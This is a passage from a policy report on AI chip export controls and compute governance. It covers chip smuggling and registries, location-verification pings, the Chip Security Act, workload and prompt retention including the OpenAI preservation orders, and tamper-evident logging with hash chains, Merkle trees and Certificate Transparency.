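Even an accurate inventory may not show who ends up with the chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. TSMC made these chips to order; they were not diverted American accelerators. It could have accounted for every one without knowing they were going to Huawei, so an inventory needs reliable customer files as well.

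Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move in total. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, estimated that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, calls diversion to China "indisputable" but says its exact volume is unknown. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, citing two unnamed people, reports that US authorities have gone beyond paperwork and secretly put trackers in some shipments under investigation.

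On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were smuggled to China. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) covers both statements.

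Senators from both parties were skeptical of Nvidia's conduct, and the hearing didn't settle whether they were right. But Huang's two statements are compatible, because a manufacturer can check its buyer properly and still lose track of a chip after the second or third resale. The chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related documents (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those documents can't show where a chip went if none of the later owners told Nvidia.

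### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would track each chip from one owner to the next. CSET wants a single body to know where every exported chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, and to check that it is there. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If each owner were responsible only for its own chips, a chip could disappear from the records when it changed hands.

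For the checks, CSET favors "pings" backed by physical inspections. A server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes one millisecond proves that the chip is within 150 kilometers. Someone cheating can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key.

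The method is much better at identifying a country than a building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure for its accuracy, which is about 20 miles at best. Central Singapore is less than 20 miles from Johor Bahru in Malaysia, so a ping might not even show which of the two countries a chip was in. It couldn't show whether the chip was in a licensed data hall or in the warehouse next door. Avellar and Grunewald point out that pings also reveal little while chips are in transit or storage. Pings couldn't have reached chip 4471 while it was in its storage cage or on its way to the repair center.

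Estimates of the cost of verifying chip locations differ. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from a think tank that supports the idea, estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks people have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings.

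### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. The House bill dates from May 15, 2025, and passed its committee 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). As of December 4, 2026, it was one of three chip bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defense bill. Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on the day of the hearing (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it has not yet, and its wording could still change.

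A June 2026 version is the best guide to the details. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have the Commerce Department require, within a year of the act's passage, a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. This could be a ping or a periodic inventory at the customer's site. Alternatively, an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, could attest that it can account for all its chips. An American company would have to certify that it controlled the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Including repair and disposal is sensible, since a chip can easily go missing at either stage.

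Commerce could also keep a registry of each exported chip's location and current user, and require manufacturers, sellers and others to supply the information. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the registry is optional and that "periodic" inspections need not be random. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, read an earlier version of the bill, but the June text has both weaknesses. If an operator knows when an inspection will happen, it can borrow chips to fill its empty slots.

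The chip industry has fought the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

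Nvidia has also objected on security grounds, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, goes slightly too far in *The Chip Security Act* when it replies that the text rules these out. The June version says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but it doesn't prohibit a company from adding one. Still, the slogan is a weak argument against pings, because a chip can send a signed reply without letting anyone switch it off or read its data.

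Nvidia's recent actions make the claim of infeasibility harder to defend. On November 30, three days before the hearing, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for proving a chip's identity and location. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool's records feed into BIS audits and that it already covers more than 100,000 chips. This is a real deployment, but only about the size of one very large cluster, and Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

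None of this would give a licensing government an inventory of the chips in domestic facilities, because the June text explicitly excludes chips in the United States. The license itself would have to require one. The government could also ask manufacturers for the serial numbers of the chips they had shipped to each operator, which would reveal any that the operator had received but left out of the inventory. Those lists would not include chips bought secondhand, so the government would need sellers to report them too.

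## Workload records: usage metadata or content

An inventory shows which chips a facility has, and job records show which accounts used them, but a government may also want to know what the chips computed. Operators could record much more detail about this, but customers would lose more privacy as the detail increased. The detail also differs between training a model and inference (running a trained model for users).

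### A ladder of detail

The table lists records from least to most detailed. The storage figures are estimates for the invented job in the sample entry, which used 1,024 H100s for two weeks.

| Record | What an inspector could learn | What it exposes | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing totals | The most computing an account could have used | The customer's spending | Under 1 kilobyte |
| Job records | Which chips worked for whom, and when | The customer's schedule and growth | About 20 kilobytes, mostly serial numbers |
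| Technical signals, such as power and network traffic | Whether the work looks like training or inference | Some engineering methods | About 100 gigabytes |
| Declared model size and training compute | What the customer says it trained | Product plans | A few kilobytes |
| Code and data | What the job really was | Trade secrets, and any personal data used in training | About 5 terabytes of data, plus 130 gigabytes for each saved copy of the model |
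| Prompts and outputs | What users asked and what the model answered | Users' health, finances, work and private thoughts | About 5 terabytes of output, if the chips had served a model instead |

The figure for technical signals assumes ten readings per chip per second. Storing minute-by-minute averages instead would take less than 2 gigabytes. The figure for prompts and outputs assumes that each chip generates 1,000 tokens a second (a token is about four characters of text).

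For code and data, the estimate assumes that the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed and performed about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 65 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens would fit:

6 × 65 billion × 1.3 trillion ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

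An inspector can use the same rule to test a declaration. If the customer declared 7 billion parameters and the same data, training the declared model would account for only about a ninth of that computing. The declaration would imply that the chips ran at about 4 percent of their top speed, and the inspector should ask why.

Storage is affordable at every level, so the choice depends mainly on what the records would expose.

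### What metadata shows about training

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the Commerce Department, lists signs of a large training run that an operator could notice without reading a customer's code or data. The most obvious is size. Heim and Egan calculate that a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost at least $350 million. In 2023, a customer who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider, so the provider would have noticed a request for that many.

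The bill gives only an upper limit on the computation used in any one training run, because the customer may have spread the hours over dozens of experiments. To distinguish training from inference, the operator has to look at chip activity and network traffic. In training, thousands of chips calculate in step, exchange results in regular bursts and start again, while little traffic leaves the cluster. Inference needs only small groups of closely connected chips, which send a steady stream of replies to many internet addresses and are often less busy at night.

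Heim and Egan call this early research and give no measured error rates. As evidence that it could work, they note that Amazon's cloud business already detects customers who mine cryptocurrency. Some of the signs have probably become less reliable since 2023 because developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and software scores them and adjusts the model. Generating the answers is inference, so one training run can produce the patterns of both training and inference. A customer could also send dummy traffic to make training look like a busy chatbot. Kimpson's power monitor caught disguised training, but only on a single chip.

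Even a perfect classifier wouldn't show what the model was for. It would also help little with fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model and may need only a few chips, even when the purpose is to remove the model's safeguards.

Heim and Egan also suggest a much less intrusive use of metadata, in which providers would tell the government every six months how much computing they had supplied to each region. A sudden rise in small jobs from China might be a sign that developers were splitting up their work to stay below a threshold, and the government would learn this without seeing any customer's name.

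### The training reports that Commerce proposed

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, as recorded in AGORA, would require cloud companies to report any deal with a foreign customer that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. Commerce left the technical thresholds to later rules. Providers would have to report only what they had "knowledge" of, but the proposal gave that word the same broad meaning it has in export law, so a provider couldn't ignore a customer who rented 50,000 connected chips and declined to explain why.

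The report was due within 15 days. It would repeat much of the customer file, including owners, payment details and login records, and add these facts about the run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the main type of accelerator
- how the developer would protect the model's weights
- any security breach in the past four years that had exposed weights or source code, or had done other major damage

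An operator could take most of the first three from its own records but would have to ask the customer about the other two. The list didn't include code, training data, prompts or the results of safety tests.

In one of the proposal's examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in another firm's building. The company, not the building's owner, has to report. A facility license would need a similar rule about which of them keeps the records.

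The exemption for companies with good anti-abuse measures did not apply to these reports, but the proposal's two-year retention period covered only the identification records. A provider could have reported 10^26 operations and deleted the job records behind that figure the next day. Without those records, the provider would have struggled to correct a wrong figure within the 15 days allowed.

A government that wanted such reports now would need a new legal basis, because the Biden order behind them is no longer in force.

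### Who can see what users ask

A company that serves its own model can log the prompts it receives, because the model has to process them, but an operator that only rents out hardware usually has no log of prompts. A duty to keep content would force some providers to stop selling "confidential" computing, which is designed to hide customers' work from the provider.

Several companies may handle a single prompt. A legal research firm might send a lawyer's question to OpenAI's model, which might run on another company's machines. The research firm knows who the lawyer is, OpenAI can see the question, and the owner of the machines may have access to neither piece of information. A duty to keep prompts therefore makes sense only for the company that serves the model. A facility license would apply directly to that company only if it also ran the facility.

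The argument for keeping content is that metadata can't show what a user asked. Suppose an investigator suspects someone used a hosted model to break into a hospital's network. Usage metadata might show that an account sent 300 requests on a Sunday night and received 200,000 tokens, but a student finishing a thesis could produce the same numbers. The prompts and responses would show whether the user asked how to get into the network, whether the model refused, and which other targets the user mentioned, so they could also clear an innocent customer.

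The argument against requiring companies to store conversations is that nearly everyone affected has done nothing wrong. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) gave household budgets, wedding vows, a relative's illness and trade secrets as examples of what people share with its models. Opponents can also argue that a careful criminal would avoid being logged by running a downloaded model on rented machines, where nobody records the prompts. The duty would still cover careless criminals and those who needed the best models, which are often available only through their developers.

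### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

Courts can require companies to keep content. In May 2025, in the copyright case *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete (Wang, 2025). In January, she had refused a request for "wholesale preservation".

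The New York Times and other news organizations had argued that people who used ChatGPT to read articles without paying were especially likely to delete their conversations. OpenAI replied that nobody had shown this, and that it already kept tens of billions of conversations that the plaintiffs could sample. In June Judge Sidney Stein left the preservation order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete conversations because they might be infringing copyright.

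The order's effect depended on the type of account. The table is based on OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), which also gives the company's normal retention terms as of October 2025.

| Service | Normal retention of content | Did the order apply? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the customer's administrator chooses, then up to 30 days | No |
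| API (access for other companies' software) | 30 days in OpenAI's logs | Yes |
| API with a zero-retention contract | None | No, because there was nothing to preserve |

The last row matters for a licensing law because a duty to preserve records can't cover content that a company never stored. A government that wanted zero-retention customers' prompts would have to require the company to start recording those prompts. These customers may include law firms and hospitals with good reasons not to want a log.

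OpenAI told the court that full compliance would take months of engineering, but the cost is redacted in the public version of its filing. Storage was probably a small part of that cost. If the text of a conversation averages 10 kilobytes, 20 billion conversations take up 200 terabytes, which would cost about $4,000 a month at an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte. Changing systems designed to delete data automatically is harder than storing the data.

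The duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* explains that OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to preserve future data from a list of selected accounts. Preserving data from selected accounts is much closer to how an investigator would want to use such a power, because it affects people someone has a reason to look at.

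### Conversations as evidence

The plaintiffs also asked to read 120 million of the conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025 it proposed instead to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' articles. Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that disclosure on this scale was disproportionate to the needs of the case.

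Judge Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order were enough to protect users' privacy. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily, and that conversations unrelated to the articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair-use defense. OpenAI had calculated that at least 99.994 percent of the logs the plaintiffs wanted preserved were unrelated to their claims. If the sample were similar, no more than 1,200 of its 20 million conversations would involve those claims directly.

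OpenAI had kept these conversations in its ordinary business, not because of the preservation order. They date from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). This supports the privacy advocates' warning that people find new uses for stored records. A license that let inspectors read prompts only to enforce its own terms would not stop a private litigant from asking a court for those prompts. Congress would have to restrict such requests by statute.

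The case also shows that stored logs may be hard to search. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), which the news plaintiffs filed in July, alleges that OpenAI told the court it couldn't readily search its logs while it had an undisclosed, searchable set of 78 million conversations. MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* reports a further allegation that the company made tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them. OpenAI denied in 2025 that it had deleted data because of the lawsuit, and has defended its limits on sharing logs as a way to protect users (San Mateo Daily Journal's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in the copyright case at the start of November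 2026.

A rule that required companies to keep content would also need to require that the content stay searchable and specify who may search it. If only the company can search it, an inspector has no way to know whether the company found everything.

Companies could also keep content selectively. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to keep conversations that its safety software flagged as violations for up to two years, and the software's scores for up to seven. It separately announced that it would keep consumers' conversations for up to five years if they agreed to let it train on them. Keeping only flagged conversations longer avoids extended retention of most users' content, but it preserves evidence only of misuse that the software detected at the time.

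### Metadata can be sensitive too

In cases about phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected the assumption, made by supporters of metadata-only rules, that metadata is much less intrusive than content. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU directive that required telecom companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where for six months to two years. The directive did not cover the content of calls or messages. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court said that such data could produce a profile of a person "no less sensitive" than the content itself. It ruled that EU countries may not require general and indiscriminate retention of this data, even to fight serious crime.

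In *SpaceNet* (2022), the court ruled against a German law despite its shorter retention periods of four weeks for location data and ten weeks for most other traffic data. But in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it accepted temporary general retention during a serious threat to national security, as well as retention targeted at particular people or places. In a second case of that name in 2024, it allowed general retention of internet addresses even to investigate ordinary crimes, provided that companies store them strictly apart from other data so that nobody can build a profile.

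These rulings concern individuals who use communications services, so they have little bearing on a record that one company rented 1,024 chips. A chatbot's request log is more like a phone record. It can show when a person is awake and where they log in, and if the requests come through an app for people with depression, the name of the app may reveal as much as a prompt would. A chatbot may not count as a communications service in EU law, but a European government that required companies to log every user's requests should expect a similar challenge. In the United States, *Carpenter* raises a related question. A facility license could avoid most of this difficulty by requiring metadata about jobs but not about individual users' requests.

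### Keeping only hashes

One apparent compromise is for companies to keep a hash of each prompt, output or model file and delete the content. A typical hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes of 20 billion conversations would fit in 640 gigabytes. Leaked hashes would reveal almost nothing, although someone could guess a very short message and check the guess against its hash. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this.

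However, a hash is useful only to someone who also has the content. Suppose a user asks a model for help with an attack on October 5, 2026, and the company deletes the conversation 30 days later but keeps its hash. Investigators trace the attack to the account in March 2027. The hash proves that a particular conversation existed, but they can't recover the words from it. If they find a transcript on the suspect's laptop, they can check it against the hash, but if the suspect has deleted the transcript too, they have nothing to check.

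A hash can identify only an exact copy of a file. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and so does slightly adjusting a model's weights. An investigator could use the hash to link a stolen model to a training job only if the thief had left the file unchanged.

Hashes work better when someone has a duty to keep the content. Shavit's scheme, for example, depends on the operator keeping copies of the model to compare with the hashes from its chips. Under a licensing law, the customer could keep the final weights of a large model while the operator kept their hash. The customer would not have to show its secrets to the operator, and an inspector would notice if it later substituted a harmless model. The customer could still delete the weights, so the law would have to set a retention period and punish early deletion.

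Prompts and outputs need a shorter retention period because they expose many more people. A government could let companies delete them after 30 days, as OpenAI generally does for its API, and let investigators with a court order stop the deletion for named accounts. That rule would lose the evidence in the March 2027 case, because nobody suspected the account in time. To save that evidence, the company would have had to keep every user's conversations for at least five months.

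## What an append-only log can prove

Hashes work better for job records than for deleted prompts, because the operator keeps job records for years and an inspector mainly needs to know whether someone has edited them. Cryptographers have studied how to detect such edits since about 1990. Their methods take little computation, but they make a log tamper-evident only if someone outside the company takes part.

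### Hash chains

The simplest method is a hash chain. For each new entry, the operator computes a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ entry 2)

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entry n)

H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value, such as all zeros. With SHA-256, a common hash function that produces 32-byte hashes, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

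Suppose an administrator changes 1,024 accelerators to 124 in the sample job record, entry 48127. The entry no longer matches its hash. If the administrator replaces that hash too, the hash of entry 48128 is wrong, and so on up to the latest entry.

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, compared time-stamping to keeping a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make tampering hard to hide. They proposed a service that would certify when a customer had submitted a document, with each certificate containing data from the one before. The service couldn't back-date a document, because the document's hash would have to appear in later certificates that other customers already held. It couldn't use a future date either, because it would need data from requests that hadn't arrived yet.

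That protection depends on the customers who hold the certificates. If an operator has the only copy of the chain, it can change entry 48127 and recompute every later hash, and the altered log will look intact. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, measured about 35,000 signed log entries a second on one thread of an ordinary server. At that rate, an operator could forge a million entries in about half a minute.

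The operator can remedy this by regularly depositing the latest hash with an outsider, such as the licensing agency. Once the agency has the hash for October 19, the operator can't change any earlier entry without producing a different hash for that day. At an inspection, the agency recomputes the chain from the operator's records and compares the results with the deposited hashes. A daily deposit takes less than 12 kilobytes a year and reveals nothing about the jobs.

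A newspaper can serve as the outside party that holds a log's hash. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta suggested printing a daily hash in newspaper advertisements, which libraries in many places would preserve. They also imagined a company chaining its own accounting records and depositing a summary for each period, which is close to what a license might require. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's 1991 method since 1995. Photographs from 2018 show Haber holding The New York Times with the current hash circled.

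### Keys that change after every entry

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes how to protect existing log entries from an intruder who takes over the machine that writes them. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the key to compute an authentication code, hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old key. Nobody can reverse the hash, so an intruder who breaks in on Tuesday can't forge Monday's entries. This property is called forward security. The intruder can still delete Monday's entries, but the trusted computer will detect the deletion when it next checks the log.

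A facility could use this method against hackers and rogue administrators. It is much weaker against the operator itself, which could secretly keep the first key and forge every later entry. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no method can protect entries written after a takeover, and a dishonest operator controls the machine from the start.

Another proposal is for separate machines to record each other's latest hashes. If two rival operators did this, neither could rewrite its old entries without contradicting the other's log.

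### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check because an inspector must work through every later entry, up to a trusted hash, to verify one old entry. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach calculated that this might take 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events. Their system needed 3 kilobytes. It used a Merkle tree, in which the operator hashes the records and then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left.

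The table shows a tree of eight job records, R1 to R8. The formulas follow *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs of website certificates.

| Level | Hashes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Single records | L1 to L8 | L1 = H(0 ‖ R1), and so on |
| Pairs | P12, P34, P56, P78 | P12 = H(1 ‖ L1 ‖ L2), and so on |
| Halves | Q14, Q58 | Q14 = H(1 ‖ P12 ‖ P34), and so on |
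| Root | T8 | T8 = H(1 ‖ Q14 ‖ Q58) |

The 0 or 1 at the start stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. The operator signs the root, together with the number of records, and deposits it.

Suppose an inspector has record R3 and wants to know whether it was in the log at the time of the deposit. The operator supplies three hashes, L4, P12 and Q58, and the inspector computes:

1. L3 = H(0 ‖ R3)
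2. P34 = H(1 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)
3. Q14 = H(1 ‖ P12 ‖ P34)
4. T8 = H(1 ‖ Q14 ‖ Q58)

If the answer equals the deposited root, R3 was the third record in the log. This check, called an inclusion proof, does not show the inspector the other seven records, so a customer could safely run it on its own jobs.

A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the log had six records at the previous deposit, when its root was:

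T6 = H(1 ‖ Q14 ‖ P56)

The operator supplies Q14, P56 and P78. The inspector recomputes the old root from the first two, and then the new root from all three:

T8 = H(1 ‖ Q14 ‖ H(1 ‖ P56 ‖ P78))

If both computed roots match the deposited roots, the first six records haven't changed. If the operator had altered R3 between the deposits, Q14 would have changed, and the operator could not have found hashes that produced both roots.

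Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to an inclusion proof.

| Records in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size at 32 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

A consistency proof needs at most one hash more, or 31 for a billion records.

Crosby and Wallach's system also lets an operator delete old records and prove that it deleted only what it was allowed to delete. The hashes stay in the tree, so an auditor can still check the remaining records against the root. This would suit a license that set a shorter retention period for login records than for ownership findings.

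The same system can prove that a search is complete. Each hash in the tree also covers a summary of the records below it, so an inspector who asks for all of one account's jobs can check that the operator returned every one in the log. If the summaries included accelerator-hours, the root hash would also commit the operator to a total for compute accounting.

Hash functions can become insecure during a long retention period. Schneier and Kelsey named SHA-1 as a suitable function in 1998, but in 2017 researchers found two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. In the method Bayer and colleagues proposed, the operator renews the evidence before the old function fails, using a newer function to hash the records together with their old proofs. Renewing the proofs alone isn't enough, and Bayer and colleagues corrected the 1991 paper on this point.

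### Two inspectors, two logs

Deposits don't stop an operator from showing different logs to different inspectors. If the licensing agency and the export-control office both inspect a facility, the operator could show one office a log that includes a Chinese customer's job and the other a log that omits it. Both logs would have valid roots and proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their specification and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until someone adds a remedy.

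The two offices can detect the fraud by comparing the roots they received. Two different roots for the same number of records prove that the operator kept two logs, and the operator can't plausibly deny it because it signed both. If the roots cover different numbers of records, the offices can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator won't be able to produce. An operator that has split its log must therefore keep the two versions separate permanently to avoid detection.

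Someone who collects and compares roots in this way is called a witness. Witnesses see only hashes, so a university, an auditing firm or even a rival operator could do the job. Crosby and Wallach point out that a witness doesn't have to check every root, as long as each root is checked by at least one honest witness.

Haber and Stornetta proposed using a document's hash to select witnesses from a large pool, so that a cheat could not choose friendly ones. If half the pool were corrupt and 40 witnesses had to sign, a cheat would need to try about 2^40 documents, or a trillion, before drawing 40 corrupt witnesses. A licensing system would probably have only a handful of witnesses, so the government would have to make sure they were independent.

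### The record of Certificate Transparency

The largest test of Merkle-tree logs has been Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that makes wrongly issued website certificates easier to discover. Browsers use certificates to recognize genuine websites, and companies called certificate authorities sign them. In 2011 an authority wrongly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it to intercept the traffic of Iranian internet users.

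In Certificate Transparency, a certificate authority submits each certificate to several logs. Each log's operator returns a signed receipt promising to add the certificate by a deadline, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates without enough receipts. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) credits the system with exposing several authorities that browsers then stopped trusting.

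These logs are far larger than any facility's job log is likely to be. Cloudflare reports that its Nimbus2026 log holds 5.5 billion entries and grows by about 610,000 an hour. Even at that size, an inclusion proof needs at most 33 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

Log operators have broken their promises fairly often. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* (2025), counted 23 failures since 2016, 16 of them fatal to the log.

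| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Operator never added entries it had promised to add | 6 | 6 |
| Operator missed the deadline for adding entries | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Inconsistent signed roots | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data, an inconsistent entry or a compromised key | 3 | 3 |

In June 2021 Ayer's monitoring software downloaded 65,569,149 entries from Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert, and computed a different root from the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer traced the mismatch to one entry. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably flipped a single bit in its hash. DigiCert couldn't correct the error, because a second signed root for the same number of entries would have contradicted the first. Browsers dropped the log, but websites were unaffected because each certificate already had receipts from at least two logs.

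In March 2025 another DigiCert log, Nessie 2025, outgrew its database at about 880 million entries, and some certificates that DigiCert had accepted never reached the tree. Staff had received alerts about Nessie but took no action until March 31 (Blevins, *DigiCert working to address log issues*, 2025). The company had to retire three logs. It also warned that Yeti 2025, with 1.25 billion entries, was larger than anything it had tested. In July, Ibarra Lopez announced that Yeti 2025 had also "encountered unrecoverable errors" (*Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, 2025). The same month, Cloudflare withdrew its new Raio logs from Chrome's approval process after Ayer noticed that data was missing (Valenta, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, 2025).

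Ayer blames most of the 23 failures on poor software design and lists no operator that deliberately falsified its log. The record is therefore good evidence that outsiders notice a broken log, but weaker evidence that they would catch an operator who carefully falsified one. It also suggests that a licensing agency shouldn't treat every mismatch as fraud. In 2016, for example, a log operator produced inconsistent roots by reusing the real log's key for a test. A license could require a second log, as browsers in effect do, and specify what an operator must do after an unintentional failure.

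The web has advantages that a computing facility would lack. Anyone can monitor a certificate log, whereas job records are confidential. Browser companies also enforce their rules. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes near-real-time checks, a requirement of 100 percent correctness and a goal of responding to incidents within 24 hours. Most importantly, Chrome rejects a certificate that has no receipts, but an accelerator will run a job even if nobody has logged it.

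### What logging costs in recent AI systems

Two systems from 2026 apply these methods to AI. Kao's system, for regulated work such as clinical trials, turns each event into a signed entry of fixed size, so no one can learn anything about an event from the length of its entry. In tests on synthetic data, creating an entry took 28.4 microseconds, and a million entries took up a few gigabytes. Kao suggests depositing a hash after every event for high-stakes decisions and in batches for routine ones, since batching makes deposits 10 to 100 times cheaper.

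A computer normally holds new data in memory briefly before saving it to disk, and a crash during that time can erase a log entry after the action it describes has gone ahead. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) reports measurements of a system that logs decisions about whether to allow requests to an AI model. The system can either continue at once or wait until the entry is saved to disk.

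| | Continue at once | Wait for the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 27,193 | About 242 |
| Median delay | 0.14 milliseconds | 16 milliseconds |
| Could a crash erase the entry? | Yes | No, if the disk works as specified |

These figures come from one Apple computer with four threads. Adding threads didn't speed up the safer method, because entries still had to be saved one at a time to keep them in order. Building and signing a tree for 100,000 records took only 97 milliseconds.

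Even the slower method is fast enough for job records, since a facility that started 10,000 jobs a day would write an entry about every nine seconds. Logging each request to a busy chatbot would be harder. At 5,000 requests a second, the operator would have to save entries in groups or accept that a crash might erase some.

### False, missing and late entries

An inclusion proof confirms only that the log contained a record by a certain date, so an operator can build a valid hash tree from false records. Crosby and Wallach concede that a malicious user could insert garbage. In *Interesting bit of a quote*, Travis H. (2006) quotes an email in which Kelsey wrote that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

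Operators can also leave out entries by accident. Certainly's *Missing audit log entries for certificates issued during capacity testing* (2026) reports that the certificate authority issued 5,868 certificates without some or all of the required internal log entries. It was issuing 280 to 360 certificates a second, which overloaded the connection to the log. All but one of the 5,868 were test certificates, and nobody noticed the gap until the annual audit. Google Trust Services' *Missing authorization audit log entry for certificate issuance* (2025) describes a single missing entry, which the company's self-auditing tool found. A Merkle tree wouldn't have helped in either case, because the operator would have built it only from the entries that arrived.

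The time between deposits is another weak point. If the operator deposits a root each midnight, it can log a job at noon, delete the entry at 6 p.m. and rebuild the tree before anyone outside has seen the entry. More frequent deposits leave less time for this. In *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a discussion thread started by Valsorda (2026), an engineer notes that newer certificate logs usually have to add entries within a minute. An operator that deposited a hash every minute would send only about 17 megabytes a year.

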